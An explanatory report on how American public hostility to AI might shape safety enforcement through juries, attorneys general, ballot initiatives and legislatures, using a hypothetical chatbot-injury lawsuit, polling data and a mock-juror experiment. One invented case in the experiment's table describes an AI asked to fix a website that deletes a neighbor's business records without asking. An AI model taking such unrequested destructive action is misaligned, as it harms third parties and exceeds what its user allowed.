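# Public hostility to AI and the enforcement of AI safety through juries, ballots and legislatures

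## Which bodies can enforce AI safety, and how does public feeling reach them?

In the United States, no single authority enforces AI safety. People injured by a chatbot can sue the company that made it, and state attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. Federal agencies can write rules and bring their own cases. Lawmakers can pass statutes, as can voters in about half the states. Surveys find that many Americans distrust AI and the companies behind it, and that distrust can influence some of these bodies far more easily than others.

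Hostility to AI means general distrust or dislike of AI or of AI companies. Concern about one specific risk is different, since someone can worry about bad medical advice from chatbots and otherwise think well of the industry. Safety enforcement means imposing legal consequences on AI developers or operators that fail to prevent harm. An enforcement venue is any body that can make or enforce a safety duty. Lawyers use "venue" more narrowly, for the place where a trial happens, but the wider sense makes it possible to compare juries with legislatures.

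| Venue | Who starts | Who decides | What it can order | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil jury | An injured person, or a government that sues | Jurors, 6 to 12 of them in federal court | Money damages | After |
| Judge | The same people | The judge, who also rules on the law in jury cases | Dismissal, a smaller award, or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) | Mostly after; an injunction can prevent further harm |
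| State attorney general | The attorney general | A judge or jury, unless the company settles | Civil penalties (fines, often counted per violation), refunds, injunctions | After a violation, which may come before any injury |
| Federal agency | The agency's leaders | The agency for rules and in-house cases, a court for lawsuits | Binding rules, orders to stop a practice, penalties through a court | Both |
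| Citizen initiative | Petitioners who gather enough signatures | Voters | A new statute or constitutional amendment | Before |
| Legislature | A member who introduces a bill | A majority of lawmakers, then the governor or president | Statutes that create duties, fines, agencies or rights to sue | Before |

Enforcement depends on who may start a case as well as who decides it. Some statutes include a private right of action, which lets people harmed by a violation sue without waiting for the government. Statutes without one usually rely on the state attorney general, who decides whether to bring a case and is elected in 43 states. An attorney general seeking votes has a reason to sue an unpopular industry, but a popular law can still go unused if the office is overworked or the attorney general is friendly to the industry. People can also sue under tort law, a body of largely judge-made rules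 that lets them claim compensation for a wrongful injury whether or not any statute mentions AI.

Federal agencies used to be more insulated from electoral politics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer-protection agency, can write binding rules, hear cases in-house and sue in federal court. For some ninety years a president could dismiss its commissioners only for cause, but the Supreme Court ended that protection on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the result as "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities". Presidents can now direct the FTC to pursue the AI industry if they share the public's distrust of AI, or to hold back if they want the industry to grow.

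In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court also held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must seek civil penalties for securities fraud in federal court, with a jury, rather than before its own administrative judge, as the law professors Lerner and Thomas recount in *The Seventh Amendment*. If judges apply that reasoning widely, jurors will have a say in penalties that agencies once imposed alone.

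Citizen initiatives, proposed laws that voters put on the ballot by petition, are the most direct way for public feeling to become law. PBS counts 24 states that allow some form of initiative, mostly in the western half of the country. Ballotpedia's *Initiated statute* counts 21 where petitioners can propose ordinary statutes. In 14 of those, a successful petition can go straight to the ballot, and in nine, the legislature may first adopt the proposal itself. Two states offer both routes and are included in both counts. *Direct Democracy in State Court* (Boldt, 2024) describes how legislatures sometimes respond to a successful measure by making the next one harder to pass.

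Congress can override much of this through preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. Preemption can block state lawsuits as well as state statutes. Tort claims, ballot initiatives, state legislation and most attorney general cases rest on state law, so one act of Congress could prevent all of them from being applied to AI.

### One injury, from complaint to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Ana Ruiz of California asks a chatbot made by Pellam, a Texas company, whether two of her medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, and she takes them and loses most of her kidney function.

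Her lawyer files a complaint, which must describe the injury, explain how Pellam caused it, show that the court has jurisdiction and ask for a remedy, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. Because the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, Ruiz can file in federal court, where California law will still govern her claims. Public feeling already has a small effect at this stage, because injury lawyers usually take a share of the winnings instead of an hourly fee and so prefer cases they expect jurors to like.

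Ruiz is suing Pellam for negligence and for a design defect. To prove negligence, she must show that Pellam was careless. Her design-defect claim alleges that Pellam built the chatbot in an unreasonably dangerous way. This is a products liability claim, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* explains that such claims don't require proof of carelessness. The plaintiff generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused her injury.

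California jurors can judge a design by whether it performed "as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected", in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025). This test lets popular attitudes affect the verdict. Jurors who think chatbots are unreliable could find against Ruiz, reasoning that no ordinary consumer expects safe medical advice from one. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under that test, a low opinion of chatbots works against Pellam, because jurors would see little benefit to weigh against a ruined kidney.

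Pellam first files a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law gives Ruiz a claim. If the chatbot's terms of service contain an arbitration clause, Pellam will ask the judge to send the dispute to a private arbitrator, and no jury would ever hear it. Otherwise it will probably argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and it may invoke Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

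That shield does not cover information that a service has developed itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). Pellam's chatbot composed its own answer, so the defence looks weak, though the company can reply that the model only recombines what other people wrote. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) said the protection "almost certainly" did not extend to AI-generated content, but that courts had not settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle it with a bill in 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it.

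Public feeling has little influence at this stage. A federal judge with life tenure decides the motion based on written legal arguments. State judges are more exposed to public feeling because many of them face elections.

If the claims survive, discovery begins, and each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side's lawyers question its witnesses under oath. Ruiz could obtain Pellam's safety tests and its staff's messages about medical answers. Evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, according to U.S. Courts, and journalists have no right to attend the questioning. The public doesn't see most of this evidence unless someone files it in court or shows it to a jury. The lawsuit can then influence public opinion in turn.

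Pellam can next ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, granted when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Thomas objects to this procedure because judges in eighteenth-century England assessed the sufficiency of the evidence only after a jury had heard it. Lerner answers that those judges had no choice, because without discovery they could not know before trial what evidence a party had.

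Few cases get past this point. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil and Criminal Trials Completed* records 1,048 federal civil jury trials in the year to September 2025, down from 4,765 in the year to June 1990, though a change in counting method makes the comparison approximate. Jury trials made up 0.6 percent of civil dispositions in state courts in 2002, according to research Lerner cites in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The uncivil jury, part 1*. Juries usually decide the injury cases that do reach trial. They decided 90 percent of the state tort trials that the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted for 2005.

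Juries matter more than you would guess from those numbers, because lawyers settle cases based on what they think jurors would do. Lerner calls this bargaining "in the shadow of the jury". If Pellam's lawyers believe that jurors detest AI companies, Ruiz gets a better offer, even if the lawyers are wrong. If thousands of other users file similar suits, courts may hold bellwether trials, test cases that go first so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth. The verdicts of a few dozen jurors can then set the going rate for settling the other cases.

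If Pellam refuses to settle and the case goes to a jury trial, the judge and lawyers first question potential jurors to remove biased ones, a process called voir dire. Under the federal rules, which the University of Iowa's *Title VI. Trials (Rules 38-53)* reproduces, the judge may let the lawyers ask the questions or may ask them alone. Each side can also strike a limited number of jurors without showing bias, as Justia's *Lawsuits and the Court Process* explains. In federal civil cases the number is three. This process removes the woman who lost her job to Pellam's software, but it does much less about an attitude that most potential jurors share, since a court that removed everyone with a low opinion of AI could run short of jurors.

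The judge then tells the jurors to put such attitudes aside. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5000. Duties of the Judge and Jury* (2026) bars "bias, sympathy, prejudice, or public opinion" from the decision, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Standard Closing Jury Instructions* (2024) also rule out fear and personal dislikes. These instructions may not achieve much. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) that merely warning jurors against passion or prejudice does little to help them tell relevant evidence from inflammatory evidence.

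To win, Ruiz must show that her version is more likely true than not. A federal jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, so one juror who likes chatbots can block a verdict. California state courts require only nine of twelve votes, so hostility to AI can more easily lead to a verdict there. Judges can also make jurors answer written questions on each issue, such as whether the chatbot was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. If the answers contradict the overall verdict, the judge may base the judgment on the answers.

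Suppose the jurors award Ruiz $2 million in compensatory damages, which cover her loss, and $60 million in punitive damages, which punish Pellam and deter others. Jurors' dislike of a defendant can affect the punitive award most, because they typically have wide discretion over the amount. The U.S. Supreme Court has warned that evidence of a company's wealth may lead them to "express biases against big businesses".

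Pellam asks the trial judge to undo the verdict. The judge can override it outright only if no reasonable jury could have found for Ruiz on the evidence. A new trial is easier to get because the judge may weigh the evidence personally, according to advice that the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, gives its trial lawyers. Nevada Courts list excessive damages that appear to result from "passion or prejudice" as one ground for a new trial. The judge can also offer the plaintiff a choice between a smaller award and a new trial, which lawyers call remittitur. In a teaching example from *JMOL and Motion for New Trial*, a jury awards $1 million to a man with minor injuries after a car runs over his steel-booted toe.

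The $60 million punitive award would probably not survive an appeal. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court struck down a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages to a couple whose insurer had mishandled a claim against them. The trial judge had set their compensatory damages at $1 million. The Court wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution, and that the limit may be as low as one to one where compensatory damages are substantial. Ruiz's ratio is 30 to 1. Nine to one would leave her $18 million in punitive damages, and one to one would leave $2 million.

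She has a better case for a high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages than the *State Farm* couple had, because courts look mainly at how reprehensible the conduct was, including whether the harm was physical and whether the defendant disregarded other people's health or safety. But jurors may not use her case to punish Pellam for everything they dislike about AI. The Court held that jurors may punish a company only for the acts that injured the person suing, and not because they find it "unsavory".

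Appeals judges review the size of a punitive award afresh. They have much less freedom to overturn the jury's findings of fact, which the Seventh Amendment protects in federal courts. Jurors also give no official reasons for their findings, so if hostility to AI tipped a jury toward a $2 million compensatory verdict, that verdict would look the same on paper as one the evidence required.

### Why this is mainly an American question

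The United States is almost the only country that still requires civil jury trials, according to Lerner and Thomas. Continental Europe never had a comparable institution, and England, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have nearly abolished theirs. The Seventh Amendment binds only federal courts, but nearly every state constitution guarantees a civil jury in some cases. Americans of the founding period valued juries partly because colonial jurors had refused to apply hated British laws, especially tax laws.

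The two scholars disagree about whether that history still justifies the jury. Thomas wants jurors to recover the authority that judges and legislatures have taken from them. Lerner would repeal the Seventh Amendment because, she argues, citizens now elect their lawmakers, and twelve people should not be able to nullify the laws those lawmakers pass. The law professor Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, proposes something in between, with juries of experts for complex AI cases. He cites precedents as old as a 1394 jury of cooks and fishmongers who tried a man for selling bad food. He also relies on a 1980 appeals court ruling, which few courts have followed, that a case can be too complex for ordinary jurors. Frazier is worried about whether jurors can understand these cases, not about bias. But a panel of specialists would also exclude much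 of the public's hostility, and it might introduce the specialists' own sympathy for their field.

In the European Union, officials do most of the enforcement. The AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, assigns it to national authorities and, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, to the European Commission. The Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anyone may complain to a national authority, but officials decide how to respond, so public feeling affects enforcement mainly when elected politicians write the law. A European plaintiff in Ruiz's position could still sue for compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. A professional judge would hear her claim, and in most member states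 she could not ask for punitive damages.

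## How hostile is the public to AI, and what does it object to?

Most Americans are wary of AI, and they distrust the companies that build it more than they dislike the technology. The best long-running measure comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Since 2021 it has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or equally excited and concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent felt both equally.

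The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, by age.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The 2021 question began with a short definition of AI, according to the topline from the Pew Research Center (2026). The 2022 question omitted the definition, but the result was almost the same. Since 2023 the total has hardly moved, but adults under 30 have become much more worried and people aged 50 to 64 have become less worried.

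People who are more concerned than excited about AI are not necessarily hostile to it, and fewer people expect its overall effect to be negative. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 40 percent expected AI to affect society negatively over 20 years and 16 percent expected a positive effect. More respondents, 59 percent, had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, hired YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution on the list, compared with 20 percent for the federal government. Anthropic has a stake in such polls but had no obvious reason to invent that result.

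Many of these people use AI anyway. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to Pew. Users are less pessimistic about AI than others. In a University of Pennsylvania survey (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026), 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and income. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who like AI may just use it more.

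### What people object to

Anthropic showed people 20 possible harms and asked how worried they were about each. Job loss worried the most people (64 percent), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). Each of the other 17 harms worried at least a quarter of people but fewer than half.

Annenberg asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 whether AI would have a positive or negative impact in 13 areas, and subtracted the share who answered negative from the share who answered positive. Personal privacy and data security scored lowest, at minus 63 points, followed by children's safety online (minus 50), jobs (minus 46) and the accuracy of news and information online (minus 39). Only medical research had a positive score, plus 41. Jobs rank third here but first on Anthropic's list, partly because Anthropic measured personal worry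 rather than expectations.

Fear of job losses from AI is growing. In June 2026, 71 percent of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024. Support for government action has grown faster. The share who told the polling firm Ipsos that the government should act to prevent AI job losses rose from 43 percent in April 2023 to 72 percent in January 2026, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. Still, most workers don't seem to think their own job will disappear soon. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 5 percent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, while more than half of Anthropic's staff expected this of their own jobs.

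Enforcing a safety duty does little about job loss. A program that does an accountant's work well is not defective, and product liability law would not recognize the accountant's lost job as an injury.

Opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, grew faster in 2026 than any other objection. Annenberg found that opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in the summer, while views of AI in general stayed flat. Frequent AI users opposed them almost as often as people who never use AI. Cost is one reason. Electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in 2025, and data centers accounted for roughly 40 percent of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

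Public concern about children's safety probably includes fear of what a chatbot might say to a child, but the Annenberg and Anthropic surveys didn't measure that fear separately. Annenberg asked about children's safety online in general. Anthropic found that 52 percent wanted the government to take more than a minimal role on AI and child safety, second only to privacy at 56 percent.

Other objections concern how AI will affect people's relationships and sense of purpose. In a national Elon University poll taken in May, 69 percent of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 64 percent agreed that it would undermine "our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing people in most tasks (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026).

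Public concern about losing control of advanced AI ranks high or low depending on how pollsters ask about it. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, 64 percent said AI is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. But respondents to Anthropic's survey worried more about people misusing AI, through crime, surveillance or terrorism, than about AI "going rogue".

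Both results can be true. Almost nobody would argue against humans staying in control, so agreeing with that is weaker evidence of public concern than saying one is worried. In an Associated Press story about the poll, published by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver named job loss as his main concern, picturing self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate. He then brought up the film *Terminator* and said he couldn't do anything to control where AI was going.

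### Party and country

AI divides the parties less than most issues do, although the gap may be widening. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Until then, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats. By September 2026, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found a smaller gap, 71 to 66 percent, in a poll for The Economist. The two pollsters use different methods, which may explain part of the change. Some Republicans may also have followed President Trump, who has resisted calls to slow AI down.

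Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends on which party is in power. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 61 percent. Yet most people in both parties want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

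Concern about AI was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In 2025, 59 percent of respondents worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford data cited by Axios (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with Pew's 16 percent of Americans who expect a positive effect on society, because Pew also let people say that good and bad would balance out.

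### How wording changes the answer

Polls on data centers show how much results can depend on the wording of the question and the answers available. In early March 2026 Gallup found 71 percent of Americans opposed to AI data centers in their area and 27 percent in favor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Annenberg's spring survey, taken at about the same time, found 49 percent opposed. Almost all of Gallup's respondents took a side, whereas Annenberg's could say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did so in its summer survey. Gallup also asked about "AI" data centers, while Annenberg asked only about data centers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that Politico found 37 percent in support and 28 percent opposed,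 but that support fell to 23 percent when the question added $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill.

Answers about the pace of AI are steadier. In February 2026, Pew found that 63 percent said AI was moving "too quickly" and 16 percent were unsure. The Associated Press and NORC found 64 percent saying so in September, and YouGov found 71 percent in early May.

Some surveys brief people before asking for their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts fear AI programs that humans cannot control, then set out what other experts think. Answers collected this way are a poor guide to what the public ordinarily thinks, but they may be a better guide to the views of jurors, who also hear both sides before they decide.

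### From a poll answer to a vote, a complaint or a verdict

Few voters consider AI the biggest issue facing the country. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent chose AI and 29 percent chose the cost of living. Counting second choices, AI reached 4 percent and the cost of living 46 percent. These figures somewhat understate AI's influence on voting, since a voter angry about an electricity bill may blame a data center. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that AI would be "background music" in the 2026 elections, adding to economic anxieties.

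Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to choose. In the September poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in its midterm report that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Ballot measures let people vote on AI rules without choosing a party.

Data centers are the main exception, because each has an address, a permit and neighbors who can attend a meeting. Developers canceled a record number of data center projects in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro figures cited by Axios.

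A lawsuit needs someone with an injury that a court can trace to a product, and most of the common objections to AI don't involve one. Users are the most likely to have such an injury, but they think better of AI than non-users do. Some may blame themselves for trusting a chatbot, or never learn that its answer caused the harm. Non-users can bring their harsher views to a jury, but they will be judging one company's conduct toward one person. Surveys of jurors' views of corporations are a better guide to that judgment than any poll on AI.

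### How much of the hostility concerns safety

Most of the hostility is about things other than safety, if safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems. The two most common fears in Anthropic's survey, job loss and mental dependency, would remain even if every AI product worked as its maker promised. Misinformation and privacy are partly safety concerns, since a false medical answer or a leak of health records can do serious harm, though a silly fake video usually does not. Terrorism and rogue AI clearly count as safety concerns, and each worried between a quarter and a half of respondents.

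Support for safety enforcement is broader than that. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent of respondents put holding companies legally liable for harm among their top three choices, more than any other option. Forty-four percent chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 27 percent chose slowing development. So liability appeals to many people who worry most about their jobs, and they may expect it to help them more than it can.

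The public is less sure who should enforce AI rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in its spring survey that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent were not sure. Republicans and Democrats were equally unlikely to favor the states. Most current ways to hold an AI company responsible depend on state law, so an industry campaign for a single federal standard would start with public opinion partly in its favor.

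Politicians can also respond to the hostility without regulating AI systems. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centers. This may satisfy many angry residents, but it imposes no duties on the companies whose chatbots run in existing data centers.

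## Do jurors who distrust AI decide against AI companies?

The simple theory is that they do, because jurors come from the public and most of the public distrusts AI companies. On this theory, a company like Pellam should expect to lose. Many people who work in corporate defense have a similar worry. In Law360's *Mitigating The Risk Of Antiestablishment Jurors*, consultants at the firm Persuasion Strategies point to the litigation against social media companies and warn that jurors with anti-corporate bias and a tendency toward conspiratorial thinking endanger corporate defendants.

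There is plenty of evidence that potential jurors dislike big companies, but much less that this dislike changes verdicts. A recent experiment suggests that blaming AI can work against the injured person.

### What potential jurors think of corporations

In February 2025 the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe, which defends companies in court, surveyed 1,282 people eligible for jury duty in 14 states. Forty-five percent agreed that they were biased against big corporations, according to ABA Journal's *Distrusting justice system and institutions, Americans will take back power*. Orrick (2026) reports 47 percent, nearly double the 2018 figure. In a lawsuit between a person and a large corporation, 56 percent said they would lean toward the person and 10 percent toward the corporation. Sixty-five percent thought judges and juries should put the community ahead of the letter of the law when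 the two conflict, up from 52 percent in 2022.

Orrick paid for the survey and defends companies in jury trials, so it benefits if companies fear hostile juries. But it also has a reason to get the numbers right, because its trial teams use them to plan cases.

The same respondents were skeptical of plaintiffs. Seventy-two percent agreed that people often bring false claims to get money they don't deserve, and 84 percent agreed that people too often blame others for their problems. But 84 percent also agreed that companies consistently put profits over consumers' health and safety. At least two-thirds of the sample therefore agreed with both of the last two statements. Part of that overlap comes from the format, because people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. But a juror can sincerely hold both views, and in a case about a chatbot's bad advice, the first would favor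 the company and the second the plaintiff.

Orrick asked about corporations in general. The litigation consultancy IMS Legal Strategies asked about AI, but it surveyed only 210 jury-eligible people, between late 2023 and early 2024, and many more Americans have used chatbots since then.

### Does using AI make a defendant look worse?

Professors Joseph Avery, Camilla Hrdy and Mike Schuster have come closest to testing whether AI itself prejudices jurors. They described a company that took trade secrets from a competitor's website. Some participants read that the company had used AI, and others read that a team of workers had done it by hand. According to Rutgers, where Hrdy teaches law, 73.3 percent held the company liable in the AI version and 60.3 percent in the human version. Participants in a patent experiment, *When machines invent* (2026), also found infringement more often, awarded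 more money and thought the company less ethical when AI had designed the product instead of human engineers.

Practicing lawyers have questioned how broadly the trade secret result applies. In Foley's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, Pradhan doubts that the AI label can be separated so cleanly from the conduct. He argues that a person who requests ten price quotes by hand probably isn't trying to steal a database, while someone who sends a bot to collect a million probably is. In Fenwick's *Can Jurors’ ‘Anti-AI Bias’ Affect Trade Secret Litigation?*, Jessica Kaempf expects any bias to vary with the jury pool and perhaps to fade as AI becomes normal. It may not fade quickly, since Pew found no drop in overall concern as chatbot use spread.

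Both experiments varied what the defendant did. Neither compared jurors who distrust AI with jurors who like it, and neither involved an injury. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would record each mock juror's opinion of AI and then ask for a verdict in a case like Ruiz's.

### Who pays for the AI's share of the blame

An AI system is not a legal person, so Ruiz can sue Pellam but not Pellam's chatbot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how jurors assign the blame they would like to put on the machine. The study, funded by university and federal research grants, recruited 199 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of most juries, and had to pass a short lesson on carelessness, causation and foreseeability.

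Each participant judged two of four invented lawsuits. In all four, a victim who had lost $100,000 sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that built and deployed it.

| Case | What went wrong | Did the company contribute? | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer plays one to her husband to get a ransom | No evidence that its tool made the recording | 15.6% |
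| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor and fasts on a friend's advice | No, the AI's diet was safe | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduces long excerpts for strangers | Yes, it trained the AI on the upload | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A man asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes his neighbor's business records | Yes, its AI deleted them without asking | 37.1% |

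Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers in both cases passed an attention check, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI's share ranged from 2 percent to 100 percent, with two answers giving it all the fault. One participant gave the AI 65 percent for deleting the business records and declined to blame the company separately because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

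The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent), the victim's share, the user's share or both rose, so the company did not simply inherit the AI's share. The victim's share alone rose in 23 answers, the user's alone in 31, and both in 17.

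A less demanding benchmark scales up everyone's share in proportion, as American courts usually do when one wrongdoer is bankrupt. By this measure, the victim or the user received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent), and the victim received some of it in 13. Most participants never blamed the AI. Even by the more demanding benchmark, the victim's share rose in only about a tenth of all 389 valid answers.

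### What the shifted blame costs

How much a victim loses by being partly at fault depends on the state. Most states use some version of comparative negligence, in which the court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault. Contributory negligence, which survives in Maryland and a few other places, bars any award to a victim who was at fault at all. On a $100,000 injury, a victim with 1 percent of the fault collects $99,000 under pure comparative negligence and nothing under contributory negligence.

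Three of the participants initially divided the fault in the manuscript case the same way, assigning 10 percent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor who used the AI and 15 to the AI. When the AI was removed from the allocation, each divided the fault differently. The dollar figures below come from applying the legal rules to their answers.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Author / company / editor | Comparative negligence, both defendants pay | Comparative negligence, editor has no money | Contributory negligence |
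|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| Scaled everyone up | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $0 |
| Raised the author and editor, lowered the company | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

The fourth column assumes proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share. The person who typed the prompt usually has much less money than the company that built the model, so shifting blame to the user can cost the victim as much as shifting it to the victim. The author receives $25,000 less in the bottom row than in the top row.

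Under contributory negligence, the author recovers $0 in every case because all three jurors assigned the author some fault from the start. Shifting blame to the victim changes the award under that rule when a juror begins by finding the victim blameless. If a juror first assigns 15 percent of the fault to the AI and none to the victim, then moves five of those points to the victim, the victim loses $5,000 under comparative negligence and the whole $100,000 under contributory negligence.

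Many states compromise by denying damages to victims who bear half the fault or, in some states, only to those who bear more than half. A victim who is 45 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss collects $55,000. At 50 percent, the same victim would collect nothing in a state that sets the cutoff at half.

Few participants adjusted their numbers to protect the victim when Nguyen and colleagues explained such cutoffs and showed them, as they typed, how much money each division would produce. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cutoff, nine of them in the victim's favor, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without cutoffs. Pooling all the rules, the researchers estimated a shift of about four percentage points toward the victim, but they could not detect an effect for any single rule. One participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, a change worth $51,000,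 and gave almost the same explanation as before.

### What the experiment leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to what extent the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The answers had at most a weak relation to how much fault participants gave the AI. Someone might blame an AI out of dislike or because it seems to act on its own, and the data can't distinguish these reasons because the study did not measure hostility to AI.

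Distrust of an AI company should help the plaintiff, but anger at the AI itself may help the company if jurors blame the chatbot instead of its maker. Surveys suggest that Americans distrust AI companies more than the technology, which is better for plaintiffs, but no survey shows which feeling would prevail in a jury room.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in two ways. A real verdict form never lists the AI, so jurors are not asked to blame it and then told to withdraw that blame. Jurors also deliberate, and a juror who wanted to shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim would have to defend that to the others.

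A chatbot injury could make the problem worse, though. In all four invented cases the user and the victim were different people, but Ruiz was both. Any blame jurors shifted to "the user" would reduce her own award, and no solvent defendant could make up the difference.

The law could close much of this gap by treating an AI like an employee, whose share of the fault courts add to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to a worker and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent passed the state's 60 percent threshold for making the employer pay the whole judgment. The researchers themselves propose that careless AI companies and users should each be liable for the full damages. They acknowledge that this would not help a victim when jurors shift the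 blame to the victim alone.

### A higher standard for companies, and suspicion of victims

Jurors distrusted people who sue long before chatbots existed, including smokers who sued tobacco companies. Valerie Hans, a Cornell law professor who calls jury awards "imperfect mirrors" of community sentiment, studied how jurors treat companies in *Business on Trial* (2000). According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the book, jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals and were suspicious of the injured people who sued. Hans found no support for the simple version of the deep-pockets theory, which holds that jurors make companies pay because they can afford it.

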